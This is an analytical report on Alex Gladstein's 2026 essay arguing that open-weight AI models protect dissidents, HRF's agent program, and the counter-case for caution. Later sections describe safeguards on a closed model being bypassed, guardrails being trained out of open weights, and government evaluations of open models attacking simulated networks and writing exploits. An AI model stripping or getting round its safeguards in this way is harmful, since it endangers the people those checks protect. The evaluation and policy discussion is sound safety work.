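# Alex Gladstein's case for open-weight AI as a tool against authoritarianism

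## What the essay argues

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* is an essay by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York nonprofit that supports people under authoritarian rule. It is dated November 2026 and appeared on the Journal of Democracy website around 1 December. Some AI companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Gladstein argues that only open-weight models are safe for opponents of a dictatorship, and he accuses leading American AI companies and officials of opposing them.

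Gladstein begins by describing a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, working alone on her laptop late at night. She needs a plan for the next day's protest and won't finish before dawn without AI. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, Gladstein writes, her questions will not be private and could end up with the authorities. So she downloads an AI assistant and runs it on her own computer. She plans the protest and gets the word out, and the government has to respond.

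### What she downloads, and where it runs

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training, which is slow and expensive, sets these weights, and they determine how the model answers. Inference is running the trained model, which means using the weights to calculate a text response to a prompt. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can do this.

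ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or its partners. When a dissident types a question into one of them, the question goes to a company's servers, where the model processes it. The Oklahoma branch of the American Civil Liberties Union explains that the provider can see the queries and any documents uploaded with them.

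An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialized hardware, while others are small enough for a personal device, which matters to someone with only a laptop. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because a company can publish the weights but hold back the training data and the code. This is why researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) want more than open weights, as they indicate in the title of *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*. For the dissident, the weights matter most because she needs them to run the model.

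Local AI runs on a device the user controls, so prompts need not leave it. An open-weight model can run this way, but it can also run on a rented server, whose operator can ordinarily read the prompts, just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Publishing the weights lets a dissident keep her prompts private, but only if she can find a machine she controls that will run the model.

She also wants the AI to draft leaflets and send messages, which a personal agent can do. A personal agent is software that lets a model carry out tasks for its user, such as writing programs, searching the web or contacting people. The program around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed and which became popular in January 2026. Hermes is another. In a June 2026 post on Nostr, a social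 network, Gladstein described the harness as the software with which he operates the AI "brain", and said he can choose which brain to put in. A person can therefore run a freely customizable harness at home, but if it uses Claude, every prompt will still go to Anthropic.

### The author and the journal

Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) and, according to its staff profile *Alex Gladstein*, has been vice president of strategy for the Oslo Freedom Forum, HRF's gathering of activists, since 2009. Before AI, his theme was money. The Foresight Institute's profile *Alex Gladstein* notes that he often speaks and writes about why Bitcoin matters for freedom, and lists three books, including *Check Your Financial Privilege* (2022). His writing about AI reflects that earlier interest. In the June post, he predicted what he called "the nightmare scenario", in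 which governments would push the strongest closed models behind "KYC", the know-your-customer identity checks that banks use, until only a few trusted people and institutions could reach them.

Thor Halvorssen, a Venezuelan film producer and human-rights advocate, founded the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) in 2005. In *Our Organization*, HRF describes itself as nonpartisan and says that its singular focus on authoritarian regimes sets it apart from other human-rights organizations. By its count, more than 6.1 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population, live under tyranny. HRF launched the homepage of its AI program in May 2025. According to *HRF's new AI program is live* (2025), the program exposes how autocrats use AI to crush dissent and supports open-source AI tools for dissidents. In *AI for Individual Rights*, HRF calls it the first program in the world to do this. Gladstein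 writes as a participant, because HRF trains activists to use such tools and has helped create one.

Johns Hopkins University Press publishes the Journal of Democracy, which dates from 1990 and carries work by scholars and activists for a general readership. For most of its life, the journal was housed in the National Endowment for Democracy, a private nonprofit foundation in the United States that supports democratic institutions abroad. That changed on 15 May 2026, when Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) began to support its production. The journal publishes quarterly issues and roughly 100 online-only essays a year, including Gladstein's, according to CDDRL's *New Partnership Brings Journal of Democracy to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development*. The Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, made a 24-month grant for the journal in September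 2025, according to its grant record *National Endowment for Democracy*.

The essay is Gladstein's opinion, not the journal's. According to the Journal of Democracy's *Statement of Editorial Independence*, written when the journal was at the National Endowment for Democracy, its editors take no editorial positions and funders have no part in commissioning or editing. CDDRL says the Stanford partnership gives faculty a formal role in shaping the journal's direction, but the journal says its editors alone make the decisions.

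### The six claims

Gladstein does not number his claims, and some of them come up more than once. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Prompts to ChatGPT or Claude can reach a hostile state. OpenAI and Anthropic can read what users send them, and Gladstein describes several ways in which the material can travel onward. Governments can ask the companies for information about users. Rogue employees or spies can steal it. And in order to stay in business in some countries, he writes, big AI companies will comply with government requests, for which he points to their own transparency reports. He concludes that corporate AI products are not an option for the people he works with.

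2. Open weights are "the only way" to use AI privately. He makes this claim about a dissident doing research and creative work, about a journalist who wants AI to do the work of a newsroom, and about democracy advocates whose plans for monitoring an election must stay hidden from the ruling party. The opening scene adds a promise in the other direction: the woman who runs her assistant locally has no fear that anything will leak.

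3. Payment rules shut billions of people out of closed models, while nobody can stop a download. "As a general rule", Gladstein writes, closed models require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which many people lack, especially under authoritarian governments. An open-weight model needs no such card. Anyone can fetch one from a site like Hugging Face, the main public library of such models.

4. AI multiplies what small groups can do. Gladstein compares human-rights advocates to creative chief executives who have a million ideas and hardly any staff. An assistant makes up for some of the missing staff. He has seen activists produce online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, safer tools for organizing protests and ways to communicate when the internet goes down, all by talking to their agents. He also thinks they have no choice. Authoritarian states,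 China above all, already use AI for surveillance, censorship and social control, and he compares resisting them without it to fighting a computerized tyrant with a typewriter.

5. The top American AI companies and government officials oppose open weights. This claim arrives as a question: why are they opposing models that "move power from corporations to the public"? The line under the essay's title has a stronger version, in which the top AI companies are "trying to stop" a revolution that would empower the public. Gladstein does credit some of the industry with being on his side. He praises Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose resignation and return had just been in the news, and cites *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 that Microsoft (2026) hosts and that more than 150 companies signed.

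6. Groups that want to pause AI ignore the distinction between open and closed models. Gladstein complains that politicians and the media barely mention it either, but he singles out those who are working to ban or pause AI development.

The first claim is that a state can get users' prompts from a company that holds them in readable form. Any arrangement in which no outsider can read the prompts would remove that danger. The second claim is that only one such arrangement exists, which is weights that the user can download. A reader could accept the first claim and still question the second. The third claim doesn't depend on privacy, because even a closed service that kept every prompt secret would be out of reach for somebody whose bank card it doesn't accept.

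The fourth claim explains why open weights matter so much to Gladstein. He thinks a dissident who distrusts ChatGPT can't simply go without AI, so he expects "a catastrophe for human rights, journalism, and democracy" if open weights disappear. If AI were only a convenience, she could leave it alone, and it would matter much less who released which weights. The fifth and sixth claims concern the people who he thinks might let open weights disappear, through opposition or inattention.

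Gladstein then asks which AI tools are safe for dissidents, and his answer qualifies his opening scene. He calls local AI "the holy grail", though he writes that it is still in its early stages. Anybody can run a small model on a phone with an app such as Atomic Chat, but these models are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. The copy of the essay stored on 1 December breaks off mid-sentence just after this, and no fuller copy has turned up.

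### The July essay

Gladstein had written about safe tools for dissidents in the same journal some months before. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, July 2026) mostly describes how HRF changed its mind about what AI was for. Until late January 2026, its AI initiative had mainly investigated how dictators used the technology. Then OpenClaw became popular, and Gladstein and his colleagues decided they could help most by giving activists agents. He describes OpenClaw as an exoskeleton for a brain, which could be Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

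The July essay is just as distrustful of corporate AI. In the full text, which the Human Rights Foundation reposted on 22 July, Gladstein writes that such tools can spy on their users, censor them, cut off their access and steal their intellectual property. But he also describes a way for activists to avoid corporate providers without owning a powerful computer. The model runs on somebody else's hardware in a data center, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read the prompts or anything else computed there. Gladstein compares this with the messaging app Signal, whose servers relay messages they cannot read.

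HRF's own tool lets activists choose between a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day) from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which can read all their prompts, and a "private" model inside a TEE. Gladstein wants them to get used to deciding which information needs protection, much as they already decide what to put in an email and what to send by Signal. This is less strict than the November essay, where corporate products are not an option. Gladstein had similarly written in June that HRF lets dissidents begin with an agent on a frontier model, for harmless or fun projects, so that they learn what is possible.

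The two essays differ most in what they call the "only way". According to the July essay, in the version the Human Rights Foundation carries, human-rights groups can be sure of access to AI only if open-weight models spread until they are the norm or, failing that, if large numbers of people can reach such models through "confidential computing environments". Confidential computing means work inside TEEs. Under this second option, an activist could be safe without running anything on her own device, provided that somebody hosted an open model for her in a sealed environment. The "only way" passage of the November essay omits this option. There, Gladstein defines open-weight models as ones that a person or organization can download and run "on a local machine, with full privacy".

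In July, Gladstein argued that the top open models were rivaling the best closed ones, that the newest frontier models did not make agents much better, and that the latest open-weight models were all any activist needed. In November, he complained about the models that fit on a phone. These views can both be true, because the open models that compete with the frontier are generally far too big for a phone. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one way to let an activist who has only a small device use a large open model.

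In July he also argued that privacy-protecting agents could "dramatically expand" the power of individuals and small groups while adding only incrementally to a dictator's power, because tyrants already have public-relations firms, design agencies, banks and investigators, and dissidents typically have none of these. In an interview that month, quoted in the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* (2026), he said more bluntly that Vladimir Putin has armies, banks and lawyers, "but the people don't", and that AI will soon give them nearly all of it.

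The accusations are new in the November essay. In July Gladstein warned activists about what AI companies could do to their users and urged pro-democracy organizations to adopt AI before the strongmen pulled further ahead. He did not allege that the companies or American officials opposed open weights, and he did not mention the groups that want to pause AI.

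## The case that activists need AI they control

Gladstein's case starts from a shortage of labor that protest researchers had already described. Over the last 125 years, nonviolent campaigns to bring down a government or win independence succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. That advantage has been shrinking, and the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has dropped especially fast in the last ten years. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, takes these figures from a Harvard data set and attributes the decline to governments learning from one another. These governments teach police recruits that protesters work for foreign enemies, jail a few people on terrorism charges to avoid public shows of brutality, and switch the internet off and on as it suits them.

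A movement opposing such a government has a lot of work and few people to do it. It has to find out who finances the regime and which of the regime's supporters might waver, write appeals and petitions, find lawyers, watch for lapses in its own security, and think plans through before anyone risks arrest over them. Chenoweth suggests that AI could do part of each of these jobs.

Gladstein is more confident. In the July essay, which the Human Rights Foundation reposted, he writes that dissidents can now do in minutes or hours what used to take weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. His example is a pro-democracy group in Turkey with twenty employees, whose departments spend days or weeks coordinating on a report for donors. He imagines giving the group an "organizational brain", a model supplied with transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates, Slack messages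 and the group's publications. The director could then ask for the report out loud and have a draft in minutes. He thinks dictators gain less from this because they already have the staff.

More labor doesn't necessarily give a movement more power, though. Chenoweth argues that movements win when people from all walks of life join them and when the regime's own helpers stop obeying. Serbian police did this in 2000, when they pretended not to hear an order to fire on demonstrators. Srdja Popovic, one of the advocates to whom HRF has given an AI assistant, helped lead that movement. An assistant can write leaflets that draw people to a demonstration, but it is much less clear how it could help get the police to disobey orders.

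Automation may also have a drawback. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarizes where two dozen scholars, technologists and activists agreed and disagreed at a December 2025 meeting at Harvard. Organizers may learn their trade by doing routine jobs, so a movement that hands those jobs to a machine could end up with fewer people who know how to organize. Most participants still concluded that refusing AI altogether would leave movements further behind.

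### Why the assistant has to be theirs

An assistant becomes more useful as it gets access to more information, and the Turkish group's would have access to nearly everything, including who said what in meetings, who gives money, and what the staff plan to do next month. If this information is stored on a server whose owner can read it, anyone who can pressure the owner can get all of it at once.

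People who never installed an agent can be exposed too. Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital-rights group, warns that agents give spies, thieves and prosecutors a new way to reach Signal chats that everyone in them thought were end-to-end encrypted. The encryption still works, but one person in the chat has let an agent read the messages after they arrive. The group concludes that "the only good AI agent is a private AI agent".

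A vendor can also cut off access to the tool. In August 2026 five organizations that document state violence and wrongful convictions set up a shared computing network, the Technology Freedom Cooperative, largely because of this danger. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) announcement *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) gives the example of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Microsoft reportedly revoked his account after the United States sanctioned him for investigating possible war crimes in Gaza. Patrick Ball, HRDAG's research director, says that civil society "cannot depend on big tech companies to stand up to state pressure".

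The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) has a similar grievance. According to its *HRF Condemns WP Engine for Blocking the Tyranny Tracker in Russia* (2026), the web host WP Engine blocked one of HRF's sites for readers in Russia, at the Kremlin's behest and without a court order. Neither case involved a language model, but a group that runs its daily work through someone else's model depends on a vendor in the same way, and probably for more of what it does.

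Activists who rely on a company's AI may also be refused help. In *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the security engineer Micah Lee (2026) complains that both companies use a second program to monitor every session and stop those it classifies as hacking. He reports that the program is often wrong, and that people the companies approve can get versions with looser restrictions. A dissident who wants help finding spyware on her own phone could easily ask questions that look like an attacker's, and she would find it hard to apply for approval.

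A sealed server keeps the host from reading an activist's prompts, but the host can still close her account. Open weights help with that even when she rents the machine, because she can take the same model to another host. If Anthropic closes her account, she can get Claude only through one of Anthropic's partners.

### What HRF has set up

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) was teaching activists to make software with AI before usable personal agents existed. At the Oslo Freedom Forum in 2025, it introduced them to "vibe coding", describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. HRF's *Vibe Coding for Human Rights* also lists a demonstration from that summer in which Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter and Square, and Justin Moon, HRF's technical lead, built a website for a human-rights organization in eight minutes by talking to a computer.

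OpenClaw turned this from a sideline into the main business. In February and March 2026, a few people at HRF tried it to see whether personal agents would make them more productive and reduce busy work and bureaucracy. Gladstein described the trial in his June post as a "fun" experiment and gave no figures from it. HRF says its leadership, close supporters and some prominent human-rights defenders attended an AI Camp on 14 and 15 April, where they launched websites and set up their own agents.

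The Agent Camps that followed are three-day, in-person events. At one in San Diego in May, just before a hackathon, activists from Nicaragua, Hong Kong, Rwanda, Venezuela and elsewhere learned to use a product called Finite.Computer to run coding and personal agents on a customized version of Hermes. The Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026) describes Finite as a partner company that makes frontier AI accessible to people who aren't developers. But Gladstein calls Finite a product that HRF "has helped bring into existence". HRF is therefore partly evaluating its own work when it reports how well activists do with Finite.

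On 2 June, at the Oslo Freedom Forum, HRF opened an "AI Lounge", a café where human-rights defenders could try an agent. They could use a corporate frontier model or a "private" model on a sealed server, the two modes that the July essay describes. They could also try a fully local model that was "uncensored", meaning that it doesn't refuse requests the way commercial models do.

Graduates of the Agent Camps use the private mode. In June it still had a privacy gap, because only the model ran inside the sealed environment. The harness, which every request passes through, ran on a server outside it. Gladstein said HRF aimed to move this server inside too, "so that no one can see what activists are doing".

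The local mode was still a test. HRF and Finite had an uncensored model running on about $4,500 of equipment, which Gladstein said could serve a dozen people. That is about $375 each, less than many phones cost, and no outside company is involved. But he doesn't name the model or the machine, and although he calls the setup "extremely useful for research", he doesn't say it can run the agents he wants activists to have. Sharing the cost also requires a dozen people who trust one another and someone who can maintain the machine. An organization may well have both, but the woman alone with her laptop in the November essay doesn't.

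The frontier mode is harder to reconcile with that essay's rejection of corporate products, unless Gladstein means only that they are not an option for sensitive work. The Human Rights Foundation has long acknowledged that there is a choice to make, and its *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) discusses the trade-offs between power, convenience and privacy. But letting activists use corporate models for harmless projects relies heavily on their judgment of what is harmless. For example, an online museum for political prisoners may sound harmless, but it would no longer be so if someone uploaded the names of the relatives who sent in the photographs.

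The program kept growing through the autumn. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) published a guide called *AI for Activists* on 22 September, co-hosted a third hackathon in Washington two days later with $50,000 in prizes, and announced six grants for AI tools on 9 November. Gladstein writes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that HRF has worked with dozens of the world's top rights advocates in the past year. HRF says it offers this help because those who confront the most repressive regimes "should not be the last to receive the most powerful tools".

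### What activists have built

The hackathons are the best place to look for results, because the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) names the projects and the people behind them. In Austin in January 2026, eight activists each led a team of developers, and together they built eight tools in 28 hours. In Nashville in May, after a training camp and with better agents, the activists wrote quite a bit of the code themselves. These are the prizewinners from both events, as HRF's *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026) and the May announcement describe them.

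| Project | Led by | What it does | What the AI inside it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer Safety (January) | Anjan Sundaram, journalist | Shares a reporter's location with trusted contacts and sends an alert at the press of a button | Recommends how to respond to the alert |
| Pathos (January) | Leopoldo López, Venezuelan opposition leader | Lets people under censorship report events and earn bitcoin for it | Helps activists plan strategy |
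| Corruption Disrespector (January) | Anna Chekhovich, financial director of Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation | Maps hidden links between people, companies and accounts | Reads registries and court filings in several languages |
| Tarkus (May) | Jhanisse Vaca-Daza, Bolivian activist | Supports trainers who teach nonviolent struggle | Prepares lessons and looks for students who are lost or distressed |
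| Zuka (May) | Anaïse Kanimba, Rwandan activist | Lets dissidents publish videos behind an invented person | Generates the face, voice, name and biography |
| Roshan (May) | Roya Mahboob, Afghan entrepreneur | Teaches girls whom a regime keeps out of school | Explains, quizzes and adapts to the student's pace |

These projects need different degrees of privacy. Chekhovich's investigators would compare new documents with their organization's existing research on Kremlin corruption, and a leak could warn the people they are investigating. This is the kind of work Gladstein has in mind. Stringer Safety handles equally sensitive information, the location of a reporter in danger, but it gets its advice from Maple, an encrypted AI service that runs models on sealed servers. Roshan mainly has to work where the connection is bad, so its makers load the lessons in advance. The developer of any of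 these tools could have a corporate model write the code and then run the finished tool with a private model.

HRF gives little evidence of how much people have used these tools. It claims success in the field only for Pathos, which it says "has already proven effective in Venezuela" because users there received bitcoin when they posted pictures of jailed dissidents. HRF published this claim within days of the hackathon, which left little time to show that the tool worked, and it attributes the success to the payments rather than the AI. In May, Roshan was still in testing, though Mahboob was preparing to offer it to 2,000 students in Afghanistan. For the other four, HRF describes what the tools can do and quotes their team captains. The January judges considered whether people outside the team had adopted a tool, but the announcement gives no user numbers for any of them.

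### What the evidence can and cannot support

Movements were using AI before HRF's program existed. The most impressive case is from 2018, when a group in Russia wrote an algorithm to go through webcam footage from polling stations across the country, perhaps millions of hours of it. Chenoweth explains that the group taught the algorithm how a person moves when putting one ballot into the box. It flagged people who moved differently, and the group found hundreds of instances of somebody shoving in ballots marked beforehand. No team of volunteers could have watched all that video. This is also one of the few cases with a countable result. But the tool was specialized video analysis, not a language model or an agent, so the case supports the argument about labor but offers little evidence about who should control the model.

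Chenoweth and her co-editors add two more recent cases. In Belarus, activists put up fake chatbot candidates to protest limits on the opposition in elections. During Nicolás Maduro's 2024 crackdown in Venezuela, AI newscasters reported on the repression. Both cases show that activists find uses for AI that nobody in Silicon Valley planned. But the activists wanted everyone to see this work, so keeping the prompts secret may have mattered less than it would for a protest plan.

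None of this shows whether campaigns that use agents get more done, or keep their people safer, than similar campaigns that don't. When Harvard's researchers held their first workshop on the subject in 2024, they considered the effect on movement outcomes an open question, according to their introduction, published by the Social Science Research Council. It was still open in April 2026, when Chenoweth and colleagues called for rigorous evaluations and planned one for that fall and winter. They worried that some tools would turn out to be "solutions in search of problems".

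The evidence so far is mostly testimony from organizers and the people they trained. Gladstein writes that some activists cry with happiness when they first use an agent, and there is no reason to doubt him. But HRF invited these people, taught them in person and awarded prizes to the best teams. The Harvard workshop isn't entirely separate either, since Vaca-Daza, who won first prize at HRF's May hackathon, took part in it. The testimony is good evidence that people who can't program can now build working prototypes in a weekend, but weak evidence about what those prototypes do for a movement six months later. Safety will be even harder to measure, because an activist who isn't arrested can't know whether her private model was the reason.

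The effect could also be harmful. Participants at Harvard's Ash Center pointed out that language models invent facts and flatter their users, and that an activist who trusts one with a dangerous decision could be killed. They agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy, but differed over how much to use AI in planning. The center's guide, *Using AI Now to Improve Movements’ Effectiveness*, is bolder. It suggests asking a model to write the best prompt for planning "our movement's next move", while insisting that human judgment stay at the center. If activists follow such advice, Gladstein is right that they need to worry about who reads the prompt, but running the model at home won't improve the plan.

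### Allies with other reasons

The Harvard participants also held that movements should own or control their AI infrastructure "as much as possible" and design their tools assuming that someone is watching. This is close to Gladstein's position but leaves more room for compromise. Others reach a similar position without being especially concerned about foreign dictators.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asks whether language models will turn out like nuclear power, which lends itself to central control, or like solar power, which doesn't. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), he favors openness because it spreads expertise, so that no single company or country can easily dominate the technology, and because it lets outsiders test models for bias and censorship. Outsiders can sometimes fix these problems too. The search company Perplexity, for example, retrained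 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to remove the Chinese government's censorship. Stanley isn't sure how thorough such a repair can be, but outsiders can't attempt one on a closed model.

Stanley also asks for more than Gladstein does. He sees openness as a scale, with a fully open model being one that other researchers could reproduce, which requires the training data and recipe as well as the weights. A dissident with only the weights can keep her prompts private but can't find out everything the model's makers taught it or left out.

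In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital-rights organization Access Now presents openness as a way to give people more agency over AI and as a path to long-term independence. This is closer to Stanley's concern about who shapes the technology than to Gladstein's concern about who can read users' prompts.

Members of the Technology Freedom Cooperative share ownership and control of its hardware, which they spread across Canada, the United States, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Europe so that no one jurisdiction can assert control over the data. HRDAG and its partners want to test whether models are accurate and reproducible, a stricter standard than usefulness to a busy activist, because their files may one day be evidence in a war-crimes trial. Several of the cooperative's founders work on abuses in the United States and Puerto Rico, and Fight for the Future is worried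 about the Trump administration. An American company's promise to resist foreign governments would therefore do little to reassure them.

Lee comes closest to Gladstein in distrusting the companies, although his politics are the furthest from Gladstein's. He calls the heads of the American labs "oligarchs" and says that ChatGPT and Claude will never be private. He estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind, a gap he considers negligible. Still, he accepts sealed servers as an imperfect option for people who can't run a model at home. He also sees "some merit in restricting powerful models", but calls it undemocratic to leave the decision to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in consultation with the Trump administration. Someone could share his distrust and still want a more accountable body to decide whether some weights are too dangerous to publish.

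## The case for caution about releasing powerful weights

Lee admits that restricting powerful models has some merit, which is close to the main argument for caution. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including the dissident in Gladstein's opening scene and a ransomware gang. The company can't refuse either of them because it doesn't see who uses the model. People who urge caution mostly don't object to open weights for weak models, but they worry about models strong enough to help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus.

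### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair bypassed safeguards, or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It warns that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released, because copies can end up on private machines that nobody monitors.

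The US government had used one of these options a month earlier. After hearing that someone had bypassed the safeguards on hacking in Anthropic's Fable 5, it used export controls to block distribution of that model and another, Mythos 5, according to a 20 July report in Fortune (2026). It could do this because Anthropic held the weights, whereas an open model with the same flaw would have stayed in circulation. Someone with Gladstein's fears could equally take the episode as a warning, since the same power would let a government cut off anyone's access to a model.

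Some safeguards are built into the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every guardrail deliberately removed. OpenAI delayed its open model, gpt-oss, in July 2025 for more safety testing, and hundreds of versions without guardrails have appeared since. Not everyone who wants such a model is a criminal. HRF, for example, offered activists an "uncensored" one at its AI Lounge.

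The hardest part of the argument for Gladstein to answer is that the privacy that protects a dissident's prompts also protects an attacker's. Once the weights are public, no developer can give that protection to one and withhold it from the other. Even the industry letter defending open weights, which NVIDIA also hosts, concedes "real and distinct risks": the developer has no control over released weights, and modified versions are difficult to trace.

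### Amodei's two fears and three proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his view in *Our position on open-weights models*, posted on the company's website on 27 July 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and there were reports that US officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open models. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter against such restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

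Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, will build more powerful models than the United States has. They could use these models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people more deeply than was possible before. Gladstein fears the same governments, but Amodei thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

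His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of both because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them, monitor their use or take them back. He thinks banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the people he is worried about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

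Amodei proposes three measures.

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Stronger models take more computing power to train, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips. Amodei considers this the most direct way to deal with his first fear. It would also help with the second by hampering the training of models that American law can't reach.

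2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly make up for the chips they lack. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Many of the companies that do this release open weights, but he says that matters far less than the state behind them.

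3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. Amodei thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has an interest in preventing them too.

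Only the third measure applies to open weights directly, and Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could put a filter in front of it and try again, while the developer of an open model could retrain it. But if users could easily undo the retraining, the only remedy might be to keep the weights private. Identical rules could therefore be much more restrictive for open models. Amodei answers that, before anybody decides, testing should establish how much extra risk open models pose and whether developers can reduce it.

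### Ball and the independent critics

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has called openness at this level "ungovernable". A government can give orders to the few companies that run frontier models, but not to everyone who has a copy of the weights.

According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball also calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He accepts that they spread AI to users about as fast as closed models do. But he argues that if a free competitor soon matches every frontier model, investors will stop putting billions into the next one, and the frontier will advance more slowly. This is a reason to worry about open weights only if one wants the frontier to advance quickly, and someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast could count it in their favor.

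Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes Ball's view and accuses policymakers of regulating the wrong thing. It points out that, by the US government's own account, the misconduct Washington wanted to punish after Kimi K3 involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, neither of which requires publishing weights.

Critics who don't sell AI models are sometimes harsher than Amodei. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading in *AI #179 Part 2* that "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticizes Amodei himself. Anthropic relies heavily on training Claude to behave well, and the essay argues that such training offers little or no defense in an open model. It adds that many developers of open models put in few guardrails to begin with.

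Still, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* looks for a leader of the campaign against open weights and concludes that nobody has admitted to being one.

### What the tests show about hacking

Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks. Closed models are usually better at hacking, so the question for this debate is what an open model adds.

UK AISI measured the gap between open and closed models in two ways. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might manage to others that require deep expertise. It also had them attack simulated corporate networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus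 4.6, from February 2026. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

By this measure, open weights give attackers abilities that closed models had a few months earlier, with no company controlling access. Open models can also be much cheaper. A full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar. It also warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could beat a well-run security team.

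The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that July. CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes also had it write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

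Those figures understate how much openness helps attackers. To see what the American models were capable of, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards, which a member of the public can't do. An attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model would get the closed model with its safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks without an obviously criminal purpose. CAISI hadn't removed any of the model's safeguards, so it regards these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

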